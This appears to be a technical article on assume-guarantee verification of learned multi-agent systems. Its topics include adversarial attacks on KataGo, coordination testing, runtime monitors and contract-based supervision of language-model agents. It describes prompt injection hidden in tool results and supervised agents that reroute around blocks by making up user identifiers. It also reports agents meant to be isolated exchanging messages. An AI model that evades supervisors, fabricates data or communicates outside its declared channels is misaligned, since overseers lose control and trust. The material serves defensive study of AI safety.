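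Each owner had taken the other robot's current behaviour as the assumption, and training changed that behaviour. A written contract avoids this because it stays the same while the networks change. Both robots can train every night, as long as each new version passes verification against its own triple before deployment. Training the agents in a fixed order, as Brorholt and colleagues did with their cars, can also work.

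Without such a fixed point, learning may not converge. In self-play, an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such agents may cycle through strategies or overfit to their own weaknesses.

### Old test results in new situations

A change to robot 1 can invalidate test results for robot 2, even if robot 2's weights stay the same. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy shapes the states it encounters. In a team, the other agents' policies also shape those states.

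Suppose robot 2's network misreads robot 1 when robot 1 stops within half a metre of the crossing. Robot 2 then enters wrongly 20% of the time, and it never enters wrongly otherwise. Robot 1's old policy stopped that close in only 1 of every 10,000 encounters, so robot 2's true rate of wrong entries was 0.2 in 10,000. A test of 10,000 encounters would probably find no wrong entries, and the tester would correctly report a rate below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

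Robot 1's owner then retrains it to save time, and it stops within half a metre in half of all encounters. Robot 2 now enters wrongly in 10% of encounters, more than 300 times the reported bound. At 1,000 encounters a day, that is 100 wrong entries a day instead of one every 50 days.

The old result carries over in a limited way. If the new policy makes no situation more than c times as common as before, robot 2's rate of wrong entries is at most c times the old rate. Here c is 5,000, so the bound is 0.0003 × 5,000 = 1.5, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

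Testing each stopping distance separately would have been better. With 10,000 tests at less than half a metre, the tester would have seen about 2,000 wrong entries. But this requires knowing in advance that the distance matters, and with ten sensors there are far too many combinations to test each one.

### Opponents that search for a weakness

A retrained robot 1 causes trouble by accident, whereas an adversarial policy is trained specifically to make another agent, the victim, fail. Around 2020, researchers showed in simulated games that such policies can win without playing well, by behaving in ways the victim had not learned to handle.

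The clearest evidence comes from Go, because the programs attacked there are far better than any human. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, learns mainly through self-play and searches ahead before each move. The amount of search is measured in visits, and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that exploited the way KataGo passes its turn. After a rule was added restricting when KataGo may pass, this adversary lost all 1,000 games. But a newly trained adversary, which loses to human amateurs, won 95.7% of its games against the defended program at 4,096 visits. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring.

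*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences against this cyclic attack. KataGo's developers had already adopted one of them, which starts a small share of the training games from positions typical of the attack. The defended program never lost to the original adversary, but the adversary won 92% of games after further training against the defended program. That training took 8% as much computation as the defence.

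Another defence alternated between training an adversary and training the victim for nine rounds. Each victim learned to beat the latest adversary and all earlier ones, but the next adversary usually beat it. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, but cyclic attacks still worked.

The table shows some of the new adversaries' win rates. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article from the institute that ran the tests.

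| Defence | New adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, December 2023 | Non-cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
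| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences made attacks harder, especially when the victim searched more. But the separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the computation used to train its victim. To a human, the new cyclic attacks differ only slightly from the old ones and are no harder to defend against. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer suggests that such rings are so rare in self-play that the network never gets enough data to learn them well.

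A later design looks better, but on a weaker test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues) combines convolutional and transformer layers and reports that the cyclic adversary's success rate falls from 70.44% to 23.91%. An earlier version of the paper, *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), explains that this figure comes from 720 games started from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The games used an existing adversary built to attack KataGo. KataGo's own defence had cut an existing adversary's win rate to zero, but further training of the adversary brought it back to 92%, so the 23.91% is weak evidence of how the new design would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

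KataGo has also moved on, with a new large network in April 2026, so the published win rates describe older versions.

### What ordinary play can support

Ordinary play bounds robot 2's behaviour only against the opponents it happened to meet, which is not enough for the assume-guarantee rules. KataGo had an excellent record against ordinary opponents but still lost to an adversary that amateurs can beat. If anyone at the crossing gains from making robot 2 misbehave, the sampled rate may be wrong by orders of magnitude.

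Hiding a network's weights does little to protect it. In the Go experiments, the attackers could not see the victim's weights, but they could run its network on inputs of their choice. Anyone who buys a copy of a sealed robot 2 has similar access.

Training a fresh adversary is a much better test than replaying old attacks, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the victim is safe. Three of the nine victims in the alternating rounds did fairly well against their own adversaries. Tseng and colleagues think these victims were no more robust than the last one, and their adversaries had got stuck during training.

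### Defences in other settings

Training against more varied opponents seems to help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) freezes each trained policy and trains a new opponent to exploit it. Against policies trained by a simple independent method, the new opponent succeeded 96% of the time from one side of the game and 91% from the other. Policies trained against a population of opponents were less exploitable than a policy trained alone.

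Training against attackers that keep adapting can also help. *GPT-Red* (2026) applies this training to language models and measures their resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to try to override the model's instructions. Resistance on held-out tests rose almost steadily during training and ended higher than with frozen attackers.

Retraining against one fixed attack can do harm. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) retrained victims against three fixed adversarial agents. The training did not converge, and the victims became worse at their normal task. The paper found one existing defence that worked, but only in a zero-sum game between one victim and one adversary, and only if the defender had prior knowledge.

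For cooperative tasks, an unrestricted adversary is not very informative. At the crossing, it could park inside forever, and no policy for robot 1 could do anything about it. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) therefore requires the adversary's policy to be a best response to some possible partner, so the policy must make sense for an agent pursuing its own reward. This restriction is itself an assumption about the environment, which a broken or malicious robot would violate.

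An adversary may also restrict the victim's choices. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an adversary that removes selected actions from agents that learned small games through self-play. In variants of a simple poker game, its advantage over removing actions at random grew from 2.2-fold with 50 states to 4.8-fold with 5,531, and the victims did not recover with more training. The paper does not test shields, but a shield also removes actions, and another agent can influence which ones. Robot 2 might stand at its entrance all day and keep robot 1's shield from ever permitting "enter", in which case the robots would stay safe but robot 1 would never get across.

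### Testing a team for coordination failures

Agents can also fail without an opponent, because their learned policies are incompatible. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose DisQ, a method for choosing which starting positions to test. It applies to agents that share a reward and learn Q-values, which estimate the total future reward of each action. If one agent estimates a total of 100 and its partner estimates 20, at least one estimate is wrong.

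For a starting state s, DisQ takes each agent's highest Q-value and adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

D(s) = Σ over pairs i < j of | maxₐ Qᵢ(oᵢ, a) − maxₐ Qⱼ(oⱼ, a) |,

where oᵢ is what agent i observes in s. It runs the test only if D(s) exceeds a threshold, set so that about one starting state in ten qualifies. Computing D(s) takes one evaluation of each agent's network and no simulation.

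Gross and colleagues tested teams of two to six agents in four simulated environments. They combined DisQ with random testing and with a genetic algorithm, which searches for starting positions that lead to low rewards. A run counted as a failure if its reward was among the lowest 5% of rewards in random testing. The table shows the share of executed runs that failed, for agents with separately trained networks.

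| Environment | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener (one agent directs the other), 2 agents | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Simple Spread (agents cover landmarks), 2 agents | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | 5.0% | 8.4% | 13.0% | 11.7% |
| Coin Collector, 2 agents | 5.6% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, 2 agents | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |

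In Speaker Listener, the genetic algorithm with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000 runs. DisQ did not help in the last two environments, and in one case it made the results worse. When three agents in Simple Spread shared a network, random testing with DisQ found failures in only 3.4% of runs.

The method checks only the starting state, so it misses failures that develop later. In two-agent Simple Spread with separately trained agents, the Q-values disagreed at the start in 22% of failing runs and only later in another 60%. In Knight Wizard Zombies, 63% to 85% of failing runs never showed a large disagreement. The method can also miss failures in which two agents agree but are both wrong.

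Defining failure as low reward is a bigger problem for safety. Low reward does not prove that the agents failed to coordinate, as Gross and colleagues acknowledge, since one agent may have acted badly. The definition also misses most collisions. With separately trained agents in Simple Spread, collisions occurred in 47.6% of failing runs and 21.7% of the others. Only about 5% of runs count as failures, so about nine out of ten runs with a collision passed. An engineer who cares about collisions should count them directly, which the method allows.

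Like other tests, these runs can refute an assumption but not prove it. The results also apply only to the set of policies that ran together. If one agent changes, the others may disagree with it in states where they used to agree.

### Agents that fail together

Suppose a collision requires each robot to misread the other, and each does so in 1% of encounters. At 1,000 encounters a day, independent errors would cause one collision every ten days.

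Now suppose that both robots run copies of one network, which makes mistakes only in low sun. Low sun affects 2% of encounters, and each robot then misreads the other half the time. Each robot's error rate is still 1%, but both err in 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% of encounters, or five a day. In general, if each robot fails with probability p under given conditions, independently of the other once the conditions are fixed, then

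P(both fail) = average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p.

Multiplying the two failure rates leaves out the variance. Each robot fails in 1% of encounters in both cases, so the variance can be detected only by testing the two robots under the same conditions, not by testing them separately.

Buying the robots from different suppliers may not prevent them from sharing a weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other superhuman Go programs that the cyclic attack also works against, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt. Similar training methods may have given them similar weaknesses. However, in the 2022 Go experiments, an adversary trained against KataGo's latest network also worked well against one older version but not against another.

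Correlation matters most for backups. If a second copy of robot 1's network checks the first copy's decisions using the same camera image, it makes the same mistakes, so it never raises an alarm.

### Monitoring an assumption during operation

A monitor is a program that watches the agents while they run and raises an alarm when an assumption fails. For a safety assumption, it can follow the run with the same kind of automaton that a model checker uses and raise the alarm when the automaton reaches its error state. The monitor must be able to observe the events that the assumption mentions. The assumption that robot 2 eventually leaves the crossing needs a deadline, such as 60 seconds, so that the monitor can detect when it fails.

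Probabilistic assumptions take longer to refute. Suppose the assumption is that robot 2 enters wrongly in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters. A single wrong entry is consistent with this. Two wrong entries within a given set of 100 encounters would be strong evidence against it, because the probability of that is at most about 0.5% if the assumption holds. But if the true rate has risen to 1 in 100, the second wrong entry comes after 200 encounters on average, and either entry may have caused an accident.

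Watching for changes in the conditions can be faster than waiting for a wrong entry. In the example, half of the retrained robot 1's stops are within half a metre of the crossing, when such stops used to occur once in 10,000 encounters. A monitor would usually notice this within a few encounters, while the first wrong entry takes ten encounters on average. If robot 2 reports a version number for its network, a monitor can also detect retraining before the robots meet.

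The agents' own Q-values give a much weaker warning. With separately trained agents in two-agent Simple Spread, the disagreement exceeded the threshold at some point in 81.8% of failing runs and in 37.6% of the others. Because failures are rare, only about 12% of runs with an alarm would fail. When the agents shared a network, the figures were 26.2% and 25.2%, so an alarm gave almost no indication of whether a run would fail.

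After an alarm, robot 1 needs a fallback whose proof does not rely on the assumption that just failed. The proof can use a weaker assumption that still holds, such as robot 2's maximum speed. Under the contracts of Abadi and Lamport, robot 1 still satisfies its guarantee when the violation occurs, but the fallback must take over at that point.

The response to a violation also has to start early enough. Suppose robot 1 approaches at 1 metre per second, its monitor checks ten times a second, and its brakes take one second to stop it. After a violation, it can travel 0.1 metres before the monitor detects the violation and another 0.5 metres while braking. If it is less than 0.6 metres from the crossing when the violation occurs, it may not be able to stop in time. Within that distance, its safety has to depend on something robot 2 cannot break, such as a barrier.

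Finally, the fallback must satisfy what other agents assume about robot 1. Stopping is safe at the entrance, but if robot 1 stops inside the crossing, it violates its guarantee to leave within 60 seconds. A third robot that relies on this guarantee then has to start its own fallback, and one violation can stop the whole team. To prevent this, the engineer can include the fallback in robot 1's model when checking its guarantee, so that the guarantee also covers what robot 1 does after an alarm.

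## Language-model agents as the environment

A language-model agent uses a large language model to decide what to do next. It reads instructions and messages, writes text, and acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "refund $30 on order 118". When such an agent is part of another agent's environment, an engineer still has to state and discharge an assumption about it.

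### Why text is harder to abstract than sensor readings

Robot 2's ten sensors allowed about 10²⁴ observations. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can receive 10¹⁰⁰ different messages of only 20 tokens. Its next action may also depend on thousands of earlier tokens, including instructions that its owner keeps secret.

Grouping inputs into blocks is also harder. Refinement works for sensors because a policy often treats nearby readings alike, but text has no comparable measure of nearness. For example, "Refund the order" and "do not refund the order" share most of their words, and two requests for the same refund may share none. Current tools for bounding a network's output cannot handle transformers of this size, so in practice a verifier can only query the model, even when its weights are published.

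The provider may also replace the model, which can make the assumption "agent 2 bids truthfully" false even if the rules and the agent's incentives stay the same. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 sealed-bid auctions with each of two models, under rules that make bidding one's true value the best strategy. One model bid its true value every time. The other did so only once, although its bids were usually close.

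### A finite interface made of tool calls

A language-model agent can write any text, but it changes outside systems only through its tools, and each tool accepts a known set of requests. Engineers can therefore model the agent using only its tool calls, their arguments and its permissions, without modeling its reasoning.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour. One of them, AgentVerify, places the language model inside a finite-state machine as an oracle that can give any answer. Like AGAR's single-block model of robot 2, this abstraction covers any policy, including later versions. It is also just as coarse, since it allows the agent to issue a refund before anyone has approved it.

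Messages between agents can have a finite interface too. Albayaydh and Zhao restrict negotiation to five message types (offer, counter-offer, accept, reject and disclose) with fixed turns, and a program checks each message before delivery. The program can block an offer made out of turn but cannot verify that a disclosed valuation is true.

### Contracts over tool calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a supervisor that sits between an agent and its tools. It records the session as a sequence of agent actions, mostly tool calls. It then applies simple yes-or-no tests to each action without using a language model, such as "the agent calls the refund tool" or "the amount is at most $42".

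A contract combines the tests into temporal-logic formulas for finite runs. The assumption may mention only what the environment decides, such as tool results, user input and the actions of other agents. The guarantee may also mention the agent's own calls. After each action, the contract has one of three values:

- **IDLE:** the assumption has failed permanently, so the agent owes nothing under this contract.
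- **FAIL:** the agent has permanently broken the guarantee, and the assumption has not permanently failed.
- **ACTIVE:** neither has happened, though the agent may still owe an action.

In Xiao and colleagues' example, the guarantee requires that an approval occurs, no refund comes before it, and no refund exceeds $42. The assumption is "true", so the contract can never become IDLE. If the agent proposes a $50 refund after approval, no later action could repair the violation, so the value becomes FAIL before the refund tool runs. ContrAgent blocks the call, removes it from the recorded session and gives the agent the reason. The agent can then propose $40, which passes.

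Finite sessions also make some progress requirements checkable. If the agent must send a confirmation after each refund, the contract stays ACTIVE while the confirmation is outstanding. ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session, and the contract's value becomes FAIL if the agent still doesn't send it.

ContrAgent can also score recorded sessions, but the final value can miss a violation that the agent committed before the assumption failed. Abadi and Lamport's contracts close this loophole. Suppose the assumption is that an authorisation service always returns valid data. If the agent issues an improper refund and the service returns invalid data only afterwards, the final value is still IDLE and the agent is not blamed. This matters less when ContrAgent blocks calls live, because the improper refund never happens.

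### How well the supervision works

Xiao and colleagues tested live supervision on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures. They used 40 tasks in each of seven domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks handled safely | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
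| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

With a weaker model as the agent, safety under the prompted procedure fell from 94% to 45%. ContrAgent's fixed checker kept safety at 98%, but the weaker agent completed only 68% of permitted tasks, down from 90%.

The same contracts did less well on recorded sessions, catching only about 75% of 5,435 unsafe sessions across 23 models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash they caught 55%, whereas in the live tests ContrAgent had reduced unsafe outcomes on forbidden tasks from 68% to 2%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the contracts do not cover, not to misread calls. The live result may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

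A second test used AgentDojo, in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other tool results. ContrAgent treats a value as untrusted if it comes from a tool result and the user did not mention it. It blocks actions aimed at untrusted targets unless the task legitimately needs those targets. Across 22 models, this lowered the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. However, the list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed system would not have. A version with contracts learned from the attacks lowered the rate to 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues tested it on those same attacks.

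With ContrAgent, the attack rate for GPT-4o fell from 47.7% to 11.1%. A filter that uses a language model to remove unneeded tools lowered it further, to 6.8%, and the agent completed the same share of ordinary tasks with either defense, 71.8%. ContrAgent was faster, taking 0.16 milliseconds per call compared with about 500 for the filter. Across all models, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call, for example because the attacker only wanted the agent to write something in its answer.

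The AgentDojo test replayed old sessions, so it could not show what an agent does after a block, which can affect whether it completes its task. In one study that Dantas and colleagues describe, a supervisor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. When the supervisor blocked one route, the agents tried others, including making up user identifiers. ContrAgent's live results show that blocking does not always interfere with tasks this much, but the two studies used different tasks and models.

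ContrAgent also scored 571 recorded sessions from R-Judge, a benchmark of risky agent behaviour. It detected 87% of the unsafe sessions, and 97% of its warnings were correct. On customer-service records from τ²-bench, the result depended mostly on which rules were checked. Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but on each of those tasks it broke a rule in at least one attempt. The main cause was a ban on combining a tool call with text for the user in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks with four correct and compliant attempts rose from zero to between 19% and 59%.

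A language model helped write the contracts, and people reviewed them. This review is necessary because a supervisor enforces a mistranslated rule as reliably as a correct one. Dantas and colleagues report that translations from ordinary language into temporal logic captured the intended meaning in only 44% to 86% of cases, depending on how the translator resolved ambiguities.

### Supervising one agent and proving a property of several

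A supervisor like ContrAgent works as a shield. If it controls every route to the tools and reads each call correctly, it can enforce an agent's safety guarantee whichever language model the agent uses. A proof about a team must also show that the agents' guarantees together imply the team's property.

Suppose two agents handle refunds, and the company must never refund more than $42 on one order. Each agent's contract limits its own refunds on an order to $42. If both agents refund $42 on the same order, the company pays $84 and both contracts stay ACTIVE. ContrAgent checks whether a set of contracts can all hold at once. These two can, but this check does not show that together they imply the company's limit.

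The engineer could instead allow one agent $20 per order and the other $22. If each supervisor enforces its agent's limit across all sessions about the same order, adding the limits proves that the total never exceeds $42. This proof doesn't depend on any information about either language model, so it still holds after any update to them. Xiao and colleagues have not implemented this step, and leave contracts that divide requirements among several agents to future work.

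Such proofs also depend on the declared interface being complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages. Any proof that assumed those agents could not communicate would have had a false premise.

The refund proof holds even if the agents exchange undeclared messages, because the supervisors enforce both limits whatever the agents tell each other. But such messages could invalidate a claim that two agents review each payment independently, since one agent could persuade the other to approve a payment.

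### What the 2026 survey found about several agents

Only two of the 38 studies in the survey by Dantas and colleagues verify multi-agent systems. One checks how a language model assigns tasks to factory robots, and the other is AgentVerify. Both turn the whole system into a single automaton. Neither provides a general way to combine separate proofs about agents connected in any pattern. The survey lists assume-guarantee contracts between agents as a direction for future research.

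The survey's main complexity result is that composing agents makes verification harder. Checking a CTL formula takes polynomial time for a single explicit model, but for several agents described separately and running concurrently, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of their descriptions. The table summarises the survey's complexity comparison.

| Method | Cost for a given model | Cost with more agents | Scale reported |
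|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor (AgentSpec) | Constant per action | Tested with one agent only | Milliseconds per rule |
| Linear temporal logic, one agent | Linear in the model, exponential in the formula | – | 5 to 30 actions |
| CTL, several agents | Polynomial in the model | PSPACE-complete | None |
| ATL, perfect information | Polynomial in the model and formula | Polynomial | None |
| ATL, imperfect information | Undecidable | Undecidable | None |
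| Workflow graph checked against an automaton (AgentProof) | Product of their sizes | Single-agent workflows only | 5,000 nodes in under a second |
| Markov chain learned from recorded runs (ProbGuard) | Polynomial in the number of states | Tested with one agent only | Two domains |

Two of the entries for ATL, the logic of strategic ability, need qualification. The "polynomial" bound is in the size of the joint model, and the problem is EXP-complete when the model is described compactly. "Undecidable" applies only to agents with perfect memory. A language model with a fixed context window has finite memory, so the undecidability result does not strictly apply unless the agent can also keep unlimited notes. But a 100,000-token window has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, so decidability does not help in practice.

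The survey may also have missed relevant work. One person did the original screening, and a later check by three of the survey's authors found 11 eligible papers that were not among the 38.

### The case for three layers

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose contracts between three safety checks on a single agent. Their example is a care robot that a language model directs to visit three residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting.

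1. The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours.
2. The operational layer checks whether current conditions are among those for which the robot is certified. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way.
3. The functional layer corrects movements as they happen. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm.

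Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption. If a lower layer cannot continue safely, it reports back, and the robot makes a new plan.

Bensalem and colleagues argue for three layers because information becomes available at different times. The robot cannot know that Room 15 is in use until it looks, or that a resident will step in front of it until it moves. Waiting for all this information before checking the plan would let the robot start carrying out a forbidden one. They conclude that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages must either omit a necessary check or contain the same three stages internally.

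The second alternative weakens the conclusion because a single supervisor that runs all three checks at the right times would count as three hidden layers, and so could never be a counterexample. The argument supports checking at different times, but does not prove that separate components must run the checks. Bensalem and colleagues reply that hidden boundaries make a system harder to audit. This is a good engineering reason to separate the layers, but it does not prove that separation is necessary.

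### Combining the layers' probabilities

Bensalem and colleagues count a task as safe only if all three guarantees hold. If these hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the union bound gives

P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

The chain rule of probability gives an exact value:

P(safe) = P(1 holds) × P(2 holds, given 1) × P(3 holds, given 1 and 2).

The care robot example uses assumed probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which give a lower bound of 0.77. The chain rule gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857, assuming that the first layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later.

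The paper also wrongly presents an upper bound on safety as an improved lower bound. The formula adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together to the original lower bound. With 0.02 for each of the three pairs, this gives 0.77 + 0.06 = 0.83. But this counts tasks in which all three layers fail as safe. Subtracting their probability, which the paper sets at 0.004, gives the exact value of 0.826. Using the formula as a lower bound would therefore overstate how safe the robot is.

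The exact value of 0.826 also differs from the chain rule's 0.857, although both are supposed to describe the same robot, because the assumed numbers are incompatible. If the first two layers fail together in 2% of tasks, the probability that the second layer succeeds given that the first does is 0.87/0.95, or about 0.916, not 0.94. The chain rule is correct, but the numbers were only illustrations and are not evidence that the architecture achieves 0.857.

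### Whether anyone can estimate them

Bensalem and colleagues say that standard statistical bounds do not apply directly, because each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps and the same instruction can lead to different plans. Testers therefore cannot treat the steps as independent samples, but they can treat whole tasks as independent if every task starts with an empty memory, the model stays fixed, and the tasks are drawn at random from one source. About 4,600 such tasks are enough to estimate a single probability to within 0.02 with 95% confidence.

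Multiplying the estimates compounds their errors. If each factor in 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 could be off by 0.02, the product could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.91. Three separate 95% confidence intervals also guarantee only 85% confidence that all three contain the true values.

A more basic objection is that dividing the system into layers may add nothing to the estimate. Suppose testers run 10,000 tasks. The first guarantee holds in 9,500 of them, the first two in 8,930, and all three in 8,573. The estimated factors are 9,500/10,000, 8,930/9,500 and 8,573/8,930. Their product is 8,573/10,000, which the testers could have calculated directly by counting the safe tasks.

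Separate factors show which layer fails most often. If only the arm's controller changes and the change does not affect planning, testers may need to re-estimate only the last factor. But a new language model changes the plans that reach every layer, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that testers must then re-estimate all the probabilities.

These probabilities are also averages over the tested tasks, not the worst-case bounds that the probabilistic proof rules require, and a hostile user can choose requests that the tests rarely included. Bensalem and colleagues cite a test in which leading language models failed to recognise 12% of requests outside their permitted area, and 71% when attackers reworded them. The 10% failure rate they assume for the operational layer explicitly excludes such attacks.

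With several agents, even sound estimates of each agent's failure rate soon become useless for the team. If each of five care robots may fail in up to 23% of tasks, the union bound does not rule out a failure somewhere in the team every time. The robots could also mislead one another through messages, which none of the three layers was designed to check. Bensalem and colleagues suggest a further layer that traces each instruction back to an authorised person. This layer would need access to every message, including any sent through a channel the engineer did not know about.
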